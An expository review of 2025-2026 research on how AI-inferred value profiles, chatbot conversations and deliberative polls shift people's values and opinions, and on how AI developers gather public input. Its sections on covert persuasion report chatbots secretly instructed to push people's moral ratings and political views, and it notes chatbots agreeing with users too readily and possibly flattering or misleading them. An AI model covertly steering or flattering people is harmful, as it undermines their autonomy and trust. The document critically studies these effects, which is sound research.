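Fitted weights and value rankings both come from answers to a fixed set of questions. A language model can instead infer someone's values from messages they wrote for other reasons, such as complaints about work or plans for the weekend. Because people never knowingly answered questions about their values, the resulting profile could surprise them, but it is also harder for them to check.

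### From conversations to scores

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) introduced the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, a set of exercises for studying how people react to value profiles inferred by an AI. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties and recruited through personal and professional networks, chatted with an AI companion called Day for several weeks. They sent it an average of about 159 messages each. Day was instructed to act like a curious friend, with no mention of values.

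Participants also filled in a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz, who developed the circle of values. It contains 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of 19 values, and people rate how much each one resembles them from 1 to 6. A language model then read each participant's chats, answered the same 57 questions as it predicted the participant would, and gave a reason for every rating. The researchers calculated each value's score as follows:

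score = average of its three ratings − average of all 57 ratings

The subtraction stops people who rate everything highly from appearing to care more about every value.

For example, one woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model treated this as strong evidence that she wanted to avoid being shamed, and rated that description 6. She had rated it only 3, and explained that she didn't really care what others thought of her. The model had misclassified private embarrassment as concern for her public image. If it had rated the other two descriptions of the same value 5 and 4, and all 57 descriptions 4 on average, the value's score would be the average of its three ratings minus the overall average, or 5 − 4 = 1.

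Across all the questions, the model matched people's own ratings exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The second figure is higher than the 44% expected if two people picked numbers at random, but some of the model's success may have come from predicting common answers. On freedom to develop one's own ideas, it came within one point 75% of the time, yet its agreement with participants was almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each rating was used. A profile can therefore look accurate without capturing what is distinctive about a person.

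### Choosing between two portraits

In a later interview, participants saw two unlabelled charts, one of their own questionnaire scores and one of the scores an AI inferred from their chats, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose the questionnaire chart and five chose the AI's. If everyone had guessed, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so people could probably tell the charts apart. They may have done so partly by remembering their questionnaire answers.

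The five participants who preferred the AI's chart gave several reasons. One realised that she had misread some questions that the AI had understood. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle, and thought she might answer more like the AI if she took the survey again. A third thought the AI had done best on the questions he had found most ambiguous. These explanations are plausible, but participants came up with them after learning which chart was which, and the choice blindness experiments show how easily people can justify a choice afterwards.

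Participants then read the model's reasons, and some changed their minds about themselves. One man had rated the security of his country 5, and the AI had rated it 2 because it was "not really something I think about". He responded, "Wait, this one is really true." But the subject had never come up in his chats, so the model had no evidence that he didn't care about it. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgment. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) later reported in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that several participants noticed the bias in themselves as it happened.

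Other participants disputed the model's ratings. It had rated one man's interest in being wealthy as low, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. He called the connection "super forced". One woman had rated caring for nature 5, and the AI rated it 2 for her. She decided that she cared a lot but did little about it, which let her accept the AI's assessment without giving up the value.

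The study shows people reconsidering their values in conversation, but participants did not complete the questionnaire again, so it did not measure whether they would report different values later. It also had no group that reread its own answers without seeing the AI's. Someone who discovered that they had misread a question might have noticed the mistake on a second reading anyway.

### Reviewing an AI's ratings with examples

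*AI and My Values* doesn't report how often people gave way to the AI. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) does, but for communication style instead of values. Its system, ASPECT, used 90 days of meeting transcripts and workplace messages. For each of 23 traits, such as talkativeness or humour, a language model collected examples of how the person had behaved, then used them to rate related statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", from 1 to 5.

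Twenty employees of one organisation rated themselves on the same statements. They then saw their ratings beside the model's, along with the examples and the model's reasons, and discussed each trait. The researchers classified 411 of these discussions.

| What the person decided | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two ratings agreed | 141 | 34% |
| Kept their own rating and rejected the AI's | 142 | 35% |
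| Settled between the two | 42 | 10% |
| Adopted the AI's rating | 31 | 8% |
| No clear decision | 55 | 13% |

Elsewhere, the paper says people settled between the two ratings in 99 of the 411 reviews, or 24%. It doesn't explain the difference, but the categories add up to 411 only with the lower figure. By that count, people who disagreed with the AI and reached a clear decision kept their own rating about two-thirds of the time. Shang and colleagues warn that five to ten reviews in each category could be misclassified.

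Some people who changed their ratings had a reason they could check. One had said that they didn't often make others laugh, then saw examples of themselves doing so. Another had given themselves the lowest rating for ingratiating behaviour, which they understood as sycophancy. After seeing that the examples were routine compliments, they raised their rating to 2 or 3, still below the AI's 4. Both changes fit the correction account, because the first person remembered something and the second understood the question better.

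However, the profiles were also flattering. On average, the AI rated people 1.7 points higher than they rated themselves on preciseness, which includes being structured and thoughtful, and 0.4 points lower on verbal aggression. One participant who saw examples of their structured writing concluded that they had been "a little harsh" on themselves. The participant may have been right, but people also have an obvious motive to accept a flattering rating.

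The examples can mislead too. Over 90 days, almost anyone will do something that looks anxious, funny or domineering, and a model looking for such moments will probably find a few. One participant objected that a single example of worry shouldn't give every statement about worry the highest rating. Others found that the model had taken sarcasm literally or mistaken behavior their job required for personality. In one case, it attributed other people's comments to the person hosting the meeting.

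In a further test, participants ranked three unlabelled replies to imaginary workplace situations. They put the reply based on the AI's profile first 42.5% of the time, one with no personal information 32.5% of the time, and one based on their own ratings 25% of the time. This seems to suggest that the AI described people better than they described themselves, but the model writing the profile-based reply had also seen excerpts from the person's real messages. Those excerpts could have made the reply sound more like them, even if the AI's ratings were no more accurate than their own.

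### The effect of the conversation itself

ASPECT used messages that people had written to colleagues before the study, whereas Day's users had spent weeks talking to an AI before they saw what it had inferred. If those conversations changed what they valued, or what they had in mind when asked, a researcher could mistake the change for an effect of seeing the profile.

A conversation with an AI can shift the values people report even if they see no profile. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner did not want to live. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and after each one answered a different set of 19 questions about their own values. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini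 for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text covering considerations already in the dilemma.

The chatbots' instructions told them to help people think without promoting any values or recommending a decision. The researchers measured how much participants favoured personal over social values:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

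Openness to change covers independence and novelty, and self-enhancement covers success and power. Conservation covers tradition and security, and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and nature. The weights 4 and 3 reflect the number of questions about each personal value group.

People who had talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values on the six-point scale than the control group, who had only read. All three chatbots had a similar effect, mostly on self-enhancement. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups was close to zero. About a third of this decrease occurred because the control group also moved towards personal values.

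Among people who used a chatbot, direct ratings of self-transcendence, the group of values that includes caring about others, hardly changed. But their average rating across all the questions rose, and subtracting this higher average lowered their self-transcendence scores. Anyone shown a chart of these scores could wrongly conclude that talking to an AI had made them less caring.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots passed on a Western emphasis on achievement and independence, because earlier research has found the same emphasis in language models' answers. The experiment cannot confirm this. The chats also kept people on the second dilemma about four minutes longer, and putting their thoughts into words may have mattered more than anything the chatbot wrote.

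A profile inferred straight after a conversation may partly describe the conversation. Researchers could measure people's values before they talk to the AI and wait before asking again. To separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of seeing the profile, they could also randomly assign people to have a conversation or not, and separately to see a profile or not. For people in the groups without a conversation, the model would infer profiles from older messages.

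### Why one shift faded and another seemed to last

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which five-minute chats seemed to have an effect on moral judgments that lasted two weeks. In the experiment, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

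| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 American adults | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 at follow-up |
| Chatbot's instructions | Help people think, without recommending anything | Push the rating up or down, without saying so |
| Conversations | One, up to ten minutes | Four persuasive and four neutral, five minutes each |
| What people reported | General values, with new questions each time | Judgments of the same eight acts each time |
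| Follow-up | Next task in the same session | 14 to 16 days later |
| Immediate shift | 0.31 to 0.43 points out of 6 | 0.5 points out of 9 when pushed down, 1.25 when pushed up |
| Shift at follow-up | Close to zero compared with the control group | 0.7 and 1.5 points compared with the first rating |

The most obvious explanation for the different results is that the chatbots had different instructions. People who hear arguments for a particular conclusion can remember them when they see the same case again, but a discussion alone leaves no conclusion to remember, and participants soon turn to the next dilemma. The studies also measured different outcomes. Despite its title, the Hong Kong experiment measured judgments about particular acts, and nobody asked participants which values mattered to them.

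The two-week result also looks stronger than it is. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, choosing a direction at random only for ratings of exactly 5. It therefore usually pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean would also move them. Averaging all the neutral cases hides this regression, because rises from low ratings cancel out falls from high ones.

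Teng and colleagues therefore looked separately at neutral cases whose ratings had started high. These ratings had not changed significantly straight after the chat, perhaps because people remembered what they had just answered. Over the next two weeks these ratings fell, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, which means the effect of persuasion was shrinking. Their check doesn't compare the first and last ratings directly, so it is unclear how much of the effect was left.

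Other research suggests that the effects of deliberate persuasion can last. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people talked to chatbots instructed to strengthen or weaken their political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, even though some of the chatbots were instructed to strengthen them. Making someone doubt a position may be easier than making them hold it more firmly. The Hong Kong experiment could not test this, because its chatbot never tried to move ratings already above or below the midpoint further in the same direction.

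### Hidden and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether prolonged, quiet persuasion by a chatbot changes people's views more than one short conversation does, in a study of 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

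Covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

How much argument people heard probably explains the difference between the covert chatbot and the open conversation better than whether they knew about the persuasion. The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas the open conversation was only about the policy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, and the chatbot in Hong Kong, which also hid its aim, changed people's ratings within minutes.

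An AI's explanation of someone's values is more like the open conversation. It focuses on one subject, uses details from the person's life and gives reasons for a particular answer. Nobody has measured whether these features make profiles as persuasive as political arguments, but a profile with reasons could plausibly have a larger effect than weeks of ordinary chat.

### Self-knowledge or deference

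People who accept an AI's profile of their values may recognise themselves in it, or may assume that the AI knows better. Their agreement doesn't show which, since many of Chan's participants agreed with random assessments presented as an AI's. Their reasons for changing their answers are better evidence. Someone who remembers making colleagues laugh has learned something about their own behaviour. The man who gave up his concern for national security because he had not mentioned it to a chatbot seems to have deferred to the AI, although its answer may have made him realise he had never cared much.

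Yun and colleagues asked participants to rate unlabelled answers that an AI had written on their behalf. On personal questions, answers based on the person's chats averaged 4.8 out of 6 for resemblance, and answers based on random values averaged 3.7. People could therefore recognise themselves to some extent, but even the random answers scored slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants said these were general enough to fit almost anyone. The exercise did not test whether people would change their reported values to match a stranger's. Researchers could test this by showing some people a profile that belongs to someone else.

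In a fuller experiment, people would first complete the values questionnaire. The AI would infer a profile of each person from messages they had written before the study. One group would see their own profile, a second would see a stranger's profile presented as theirs, and a third would see no profile. Everyone would then retake the questionnaire immediately and again two weeks later.

The stranger's scores would need to differ from the participant's own answers by as much as the AI's real inferences did. The reasons given for both sets of scores would also need to look equally personal, since a story about someone else's job would reveal that the profile wasn't the participant's. The researchers could have the model support both sets with quotations from the participant's own messages, and leave the reasons out for half of each group.

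For each value on which the profile and the person disagreed, the researchers could calculate how far the person moved towards it:

movement = (new answer − old answer) / (answer shown − old answer)

Someone who first answered 5, saw a profile score of 2 and then answered 4 would have moved a third of the way towards the profile. Noisy answers can drift towards an accurate profile even when people haven't seen it, so the researchers should calculate the same figure for the people who saw nothing, using both their own hidden profile and a stranger's.

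Suppose people moved 40% of the way towards their own profile when they saw it and 10% when they did not, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the figures for a stranger's profile were 25% and 5%, the difference would be 20 points. Seeing a stranger's profile would then have two-thirds as much effect as seeing their own, which would suggest a great deal of deference. If the stranger's profile had no effect, people were probably checking what they saw against what they already knew about themselves. If it had an effect only when it came with reasons, the model's arguments would be the likely cause.

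At the end, the researchers would reveal whose profile each person had seen and ask which of their new answers they wanted to keep.

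## Deliberative polls and the effect of other people's judgments

Most of the feedback described so far was about the person receiving it. The outside-influence account predicts that facts, arguments and other people's opinions will change reported values more than such feedback does. Deliberative polls give participants all three.

Organisers first survey a random sample of the public, then give participants a briefing on the arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of about ten and agree on questions, which a panel of experts with competing views answers in front of everyone. Participants then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussions. In the online version developed at Stanford University, software runs the groups, giving each speaker 45 seconds, prompting people who have not volunteered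 to talk and intervening if someone is uncivil.

Deliberative polls show how far opinions move when people learn a lot about an issue and about each other's views. They cannot show the effect of seeing a summary of one's own earlier answers, because organisers do not normally give participants one.

### How far opinions move

In 2021, 962 Americans took part in America in One Room: Climate and Energy, and another 661 served as controls. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions between early August and late September. That count comes from comparing participants' answers with their own earlier ones, so it could include changes that would have happened anyway.

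Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, give a stricter measure for a 2023 poll on AI chatbots, which Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. It had 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in four countries. Everyone rated proposals from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated an effect for each of 36 proposals:

effect = (participants' rating after − before) − (controls' rating after − before)

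| Country | Proposals with a significant effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 | −1.1 for using past conversations without telling the user |
| Germany | 8 | +1.0 for relying mainly on sources from the user's country |
| Spain | 11 | +1.0 for using past conversations if users know and can delete them |
| United States | 4 | −0.6 for using past conversations without telling the user |

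Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore had some real effects, but within each country the researchers detected no effect on most of the proposals.

The control groups are also imperfect. The organisers chose at random whom to invite, but only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 proposals before anyone deliberated. Five of the eight German effects were on those proposals, and in all five the participants moved towards the controls. Regression to the mean may explain some of this movement, but random errors mostly cancel out across hundreds of people, so they are unlikely to explain a shift of a whole point.

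The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points in each country from the first survey to the second. Some participants' opinions may therefore have changed partly because of what they saw a chatbot do.

Two newer polls also dealt with AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event on Colorado's law about algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. If individual answers varied as much as in the Meta poll, comparing the Colorado groups would reliably detect only shifts of more than one point on a 0–10 scale, and nearly all the effects in the Meta poll were smaller than that.

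In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their language or location. Both summaries describe participants' final opinions but do not compare changes in opinion with those in a control group.

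All these surveys asked mainly about policies, and someone can change their mind about a policy without changing their values. In the Meta poll, Americans became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations secretly, but more willing to allow it when users knew and could delete their history. They may have come to care more about privacy, or they may equally have cared about it all along and learned which rules would protect it. To tell which happened, organisers would have to ask people directly, before and after the event, how much privacy matters to them.

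### Which stage changes minds

A participant who changes their mind may have done so because of the briefing, the experts or the discussion. In Ireland, researchers gave a comparison group the same information as the members of a citizens' assembly, but no chance to discuss it. *Does talking matter* reports that deliberation had an effect beyond that of the information. This was a quasi-experiment, so the people who deliberated may already have been more open to changing their minds than the comparison group.

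Another approach is to survey the same people at several points. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session. These surveys show when opinions changed, but not whether discussion caused the later changes, because participants could also have learned new facts during the session.

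*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether AI agents could simulate participants in the Korean poll, which could make each stage cheaper to test. The agents, based on real participants' survey records, did not reproduce the panel's starting opinions or the way those opinions later changed. Agents that debated each other did not match the real panel consistently better than agents that reasoned alone.

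An experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) comes closer to combining deliberation with a look at one's own views. Some participants prepared for a group discussion by reflecting on the issue with an AI's help. Between the first survey and the last, their opinions moved in the same direction as those of people who had prepared in other ways. But discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group, and narrowed it most in groups that had reflected with the AI, perhaps because reflection made people more open to each other.

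Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed discussion transcripts from a 2021 poll of 617 people at American colleges and universities in *Beyond Polarization*. They used language models to classify 6,232 statements by whether the speaker opposed a proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). When a group's average on this scale was one point higher, its members moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0–10 scale. For example, a group whose statements averaged 1.5 would end up about 0.8 points more favourable than a group that began with the same opinions but whose statements averaged 1.

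The pattern also held for participants who said nothing about the proposal. They moved about 1.2 points for each point of support they heard. This is better evidence that listening to others changes opinions, because these participants cannot have caused that support. The overall pattern could also have arisen if people changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion.

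Supportive statements were associated with larger shifts when speakers justified them, but not when the statements introduced new ideas. Goyal and colleagues conclude that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. However, the language model scored justification by whether a statement contained examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade without being a good reason. The analysis is also observational, so something else about those groups could explain the difference.

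None of these studies isolates the effect of the experts' answers. Together they suggest that discussion has some effect beyond that of information alone, but they do not establish how large it is.

### Polarisation and reshuffling

Critics worry that discussion makes people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that this happens when people deliberate with others who already agree with them. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation, of which roughly half found more polarisation and half found less.

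Deliberative polls are supposed to avoid the problem by putting people with different opinions in the same group and giving them arguments from both sides. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) looked at four American polls and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* suggests that people who expect to explain their reasons and think their opinion will count try harder to be accurate than to defend their side.

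But party averages can move closer together while people as a whole disagree more. Goyal and colleagues measured overall disagreement in the 2023 Meta poll and in a 2022 one about virtual worlds, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. In 2022, the variance of participants' answers rose on 28 of 71 questions, compared with two in the control group. In 2023, it rose on four of 44, compared with one in the control group. The control group's answers moved slightly closer together on almost every question just from being asked twice, so without a control group, researchers could wrongly credit deliberation with creating agreement.

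These measures don't show whether individuals changed places. Suppose Ana initially supports a proposal more than Ben does. If both become a little less enthusiastic, Ana may still support it more. If Ben hears a good argument for it and Ana hears one against, they may swap. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if every pair of people stays in the same order and −1 if every pair swaps:

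share of pairs that swap = (1 − τ) / 2

In 2023, the typical τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, so about 34% of pairs swapped order among participants and 31% among controls. In 2022, the figures were 38% and 35%. Participants swapped more than controls on 93% of questions in one poll and 97% in the other, so the effect of deliberation is very consistent, but it is only about 3 percentage points. Controls, who only answered the survey twice, showed nearly as much reshuffling as participants.

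Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffling is a sign that people are reconsidering their opinions, since conformity would pull everyone towards the middle without changing their order. That holds if everyone conforms to the same average. But with hundreds of separate groups, Ana might start out more favourable than Ben, then follow a sceptical group while he follows an enthusiastic one. They could swap places without either having weighed an argument.

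### The organisers' influence

If everyone reads the same briefing, differences between groups cannot come from it. But a slanted briefing could shift all the groups in the same direction, and comparing them with controls who never read it would not reveal the slant.

As a precaution, the organisers had an advisory committee check the briefing for the Meta poll, and academics and nonprofits check the one on AI agents. Yet companies with a commercial interest in AI agents, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the second event. After the Meta poll, the share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country. They may have learned more about AI, or the materials may have made it look good. But participants also turned against letting chatbots use past conversations secretly, a conclusion that a technology company would be unlikely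 to encourage.

Organisers could measure their own influence by asking two independent teams to each write a briefing and choosing at random which briefing each group reads. If both briefings led to similar changes, the results would depend less on either team's choices.

There is less evidence on how long the changes last. The organisers of the climate poll surveyed participants and controls again after a year, close to the 2022 midterm elections. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* also describes an earlier face-to-face event that affected how people intended to vote in a presidential election a year later, apparently by making them more engaged in politics. This does not show that the changes in opinion lasted, because greater engagement could affect someone's vote even if their policy opinions had returned to where they started.

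### Whether people notice that they have changed

If people change their minds because they have accepted an argument, we might expect them to know they have changed. Researchers tested this at two events in Finland, one in 2006 where 135 people discussed nuclear power and one in 2012 where 207 people discussed immigration. They surveyed participants' opinions before and after the discussion, then asked them whether their position had changed. About a fifth at each event said it had.

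These answers were only weakly related to how much people's survey responses had changed. People were best at noticing when they had switched sides. At the immigration event, those who said they had changed had switched sides on an average of 3.1 of 14 questions, compared with 1.9 for those who said they had not. At the nuclear event, the averages were 2.8 and 1.8 of 8 questions. The correlation between reported change and switching sides was about 0.2 at both events.

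People who had become more extreme were less likely than others to say that they had changed. They may not have noticed, but someone who goes from mildly to strongly opposing nuclear power could also reasonably say that their position is the same. Random error also weakens the relationship between measured and reported change, because people can't notice a "change" that comes only from answering the same question slightly differently. The results therefore give organisers a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how they changed, but are weaker evidence that people change for bad reasons.

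They also make it hard to know whether people endorse their new opinions, since people cannot endorse a change they are unaware of. Organisers could solve this by showing participants their answers from both surveys and asking which ones they stand by. They could also show a random half of the participants their first answers just before the final survey, to measure what an individual summary adds to deliberation.

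### Other people's verdicts without their reasons

In a deliberative poll, participants learn what others think and also hear their reasons. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The study used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer had not told their partner about being a millionaire.

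Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. One group then saw how many Reddit users had agreed and disagreed with them. A second group saw how many users on each side had sounded certain, and a third saw both. The researchers had used a language model to estimate certainty from the users' comments. A control group saw neither and did a topic-selection task for each dilemma. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again.

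The researchers counted a judgment as weaker if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and as stronger if they kept the verdict and became more confident. The last column leaves out people who had already given the highest confidence rating.

| What people saw | Weaker judgments | Stronger judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
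| How many agreed and disagreed | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among people who saw only how many agreed, 27.3% of those in the minority weakened their judgment, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. Seeing the disagreement must have had an effect, even if people in the minority were less sure to begin with and some would have changed their minds anyway. These percentages imply that about 41% of judgments were in the minority, so even if every weakened judgment in the control group had come from the minority, only about 13% of minority judgments there would have weakened.

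Certainty also mattered. When people saw only how certain each side was, 18.5% weakened their judgment if their own side was less certain, compared with 5.3% if it was at least as certain. When they saw both figures, they were still less likely to weaken their judgment if the people who agreed with them were more certain, but their opponents' certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that confident allies could help someone keep a sound minority opinion, or protect a mistaken one from criticism.

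Participants received no new facts or arguments about the dilemmas, so they cannot have changed their minds for the reasons Fishkin hopes for. Learning that most people disagree can still be a good reason to think again, especially about a case that is easy to misread. It can also make people want to fit in. Many participants wrote explanations of their answers, but Chen and colleagues say these cannot show whether participants were reconsidering the case or trying to fit in.

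The group summaries had this effect on judgments about particular cases, minutes after people first made those judgments. But McLellan's students hardly changed their ranking of general values four weeks after seeing their peers' average ranking without a message. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether values are harder to shift than judgments about cases, or whether the influence of a group summary alone fades over time.

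### Deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence

Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls to judge whether AI chatbots influence people in a good way. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, compares opinion changes after a conversation with a chatbot with those after a deliberative poll on the same proposals. They treat similar changes as initial evidence that the chatbot's influence is acceptable.

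In the study, 4,088 Americans each rated some of 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and AI. Three-quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. Afterwards, everyone rated the same proposals again.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after people discussed them with a chatbot. This was true of proposals about American politics (p = .02) and about AI (p = .01). There was no sign of this relationship among people who had talked about travel. The six chatbots had similar effects, although participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment.

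Information and arguments may be enough to produce some of the opinion change seen in the polls. The people who talked to chatbots had no group to conform to and no panel of experts, yet their opinions tended to move in the same direction. Unlike the polls, however, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chatbots agree with users too readily, whereas people from the other side push back, but they did not test this.

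Hewitt and colleagues defend the benchmark by arguing that people can accept a fair procedure even when they disagree about its outcome. A conservative and a liberal will not agree on which way a chatbot should move opinions about taxes, but they might both trust how a deliberative poll works. Such a poll also gives participants relevant knowledge, and the researchers argue that it respects participants' autonomy because participants change their minds mainly for reasons they endorse.

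That last claim needs more support. In Finland, many participants did not recognise how their opinions had changed. Chen and colleagues found that people revise moral judgments after seeing only other people's verdicts, and this kind of influence may explain some of the change in a deliberative poll.

Hewitt and colleagues raise several objections themselves. No briefing can be completely neutral. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Old polls may be a poor guide once the facts have changed. A chatbot might also give people better information than a poll did, and so move them in the opposite direction for good reason. They therefore advise developers to investigate large differences case by case and not to train models to match the polls.

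Random error also makes the standard less precise. More than half of the proposals, 34 of the 65, come from the American part of the 2023 Meta poll, in which only four of the 36 effects that Chang and colleagues calculated were statistically significant. For many proposals, nobody knows which way deliberation moves opinion. Hewitt and colleagues note that such noise makes the overall relationship look weaker than it is, so their main result may understate the similarity. But when a chatbot departs from the polls on one proposal, the noise also prevents its developer from telling whether the chatbot or the poll is wrong.

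A chatbot could move opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll by flattering some users and misleading others, so matching the average is not enough either. To detect this, researchers would need to check the chatbot's messages and test whether users kept their new opinions after learning which of its claims were false.

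## Designing value elicitation for AI developers

Hewitt and colleagues compare finished chatbots with public opinion. Developers also collect people's views earlier, while still deciding how a model should behave. They can use people's first answers or let people review them, though the review may itself change what people say.

### How people's values reach a model

Most models are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between responses. Each choice, called a preference label, is a judgment about one case.

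Developers also write down principles, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in the constitution for its model, Claude. A principle is closer to a reported value because it states what should matter across many cases, though the people who write it usually work for the developer. Developers can also use principles to produce labels. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. One sentence in the constitution can therefore influence many comparisons that no person made.

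Public consultation can supply labels, principles or both. A mistaken principle affects every case it covers, so developers have more reason to check a principle with the people whose answers inspired it than to check any one of thousands of labels.

### What developers have asked the public

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their ranking and scored criteria for a good response. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, some by hand and some with a model's help. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some and rejected or postponed others.

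OpenAI does not describe showing participants a summary of their own rankings. It also did not check the final proposals with them, and acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant. For example, participants judged responses to requests for erotica without having to weigh adults' freedom against children's safety. A participant who saw the summary "you preferred the more permissive response in 9 of 10 cases" might have wanted to add an exception.

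In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI invited some of the same people back for a follow-up. Participants had first scored criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), including criteria they wrote themselves. Removing unusable entries left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and the researchers also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In the follow-up, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people ranked new responses. The response that better satisfied the criteria won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, so the criteria captured some of what people wanted, but far from all of it.

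The follow-up would have been a good opportunity to show returning participants their own criteria and ask whether they still agreed, but Hitzig and colleagues describe no such step. They warn that the criteria they supplied may have anchored people's answers. Participants also scored the criteria just after ranking the responses, so some may have chosen scores that justified their rankings.

Another problem with combining the criteria is that one person's criterion can count as much as one scored by many people. In the full version, each criterion contributes its average score multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who scored it. A criterion that 16 people score at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that a single person writes and scores at 10 also contributes 10 points, although nobody else has seen it and its author might score it differently a week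 later.

The short version can also combine wishes that few people have at the same time. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the short version, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some participants may have wanted both, but others would probably have objected to the combination.

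Anthropic has relied more on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges feedback from external reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution. They discussed what makes a character good, and Anthropic does not describe collecting individual answers that it could summarise and return to participants.

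For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in December 2025. Many first talked about productivity, then named other priorities, such as time with their families, when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. This follow-up question may have brought out what they cared about most, but it may also have implied that productivity was not a good enough answer. The interviews had no comparison group that simply answered the first question again.

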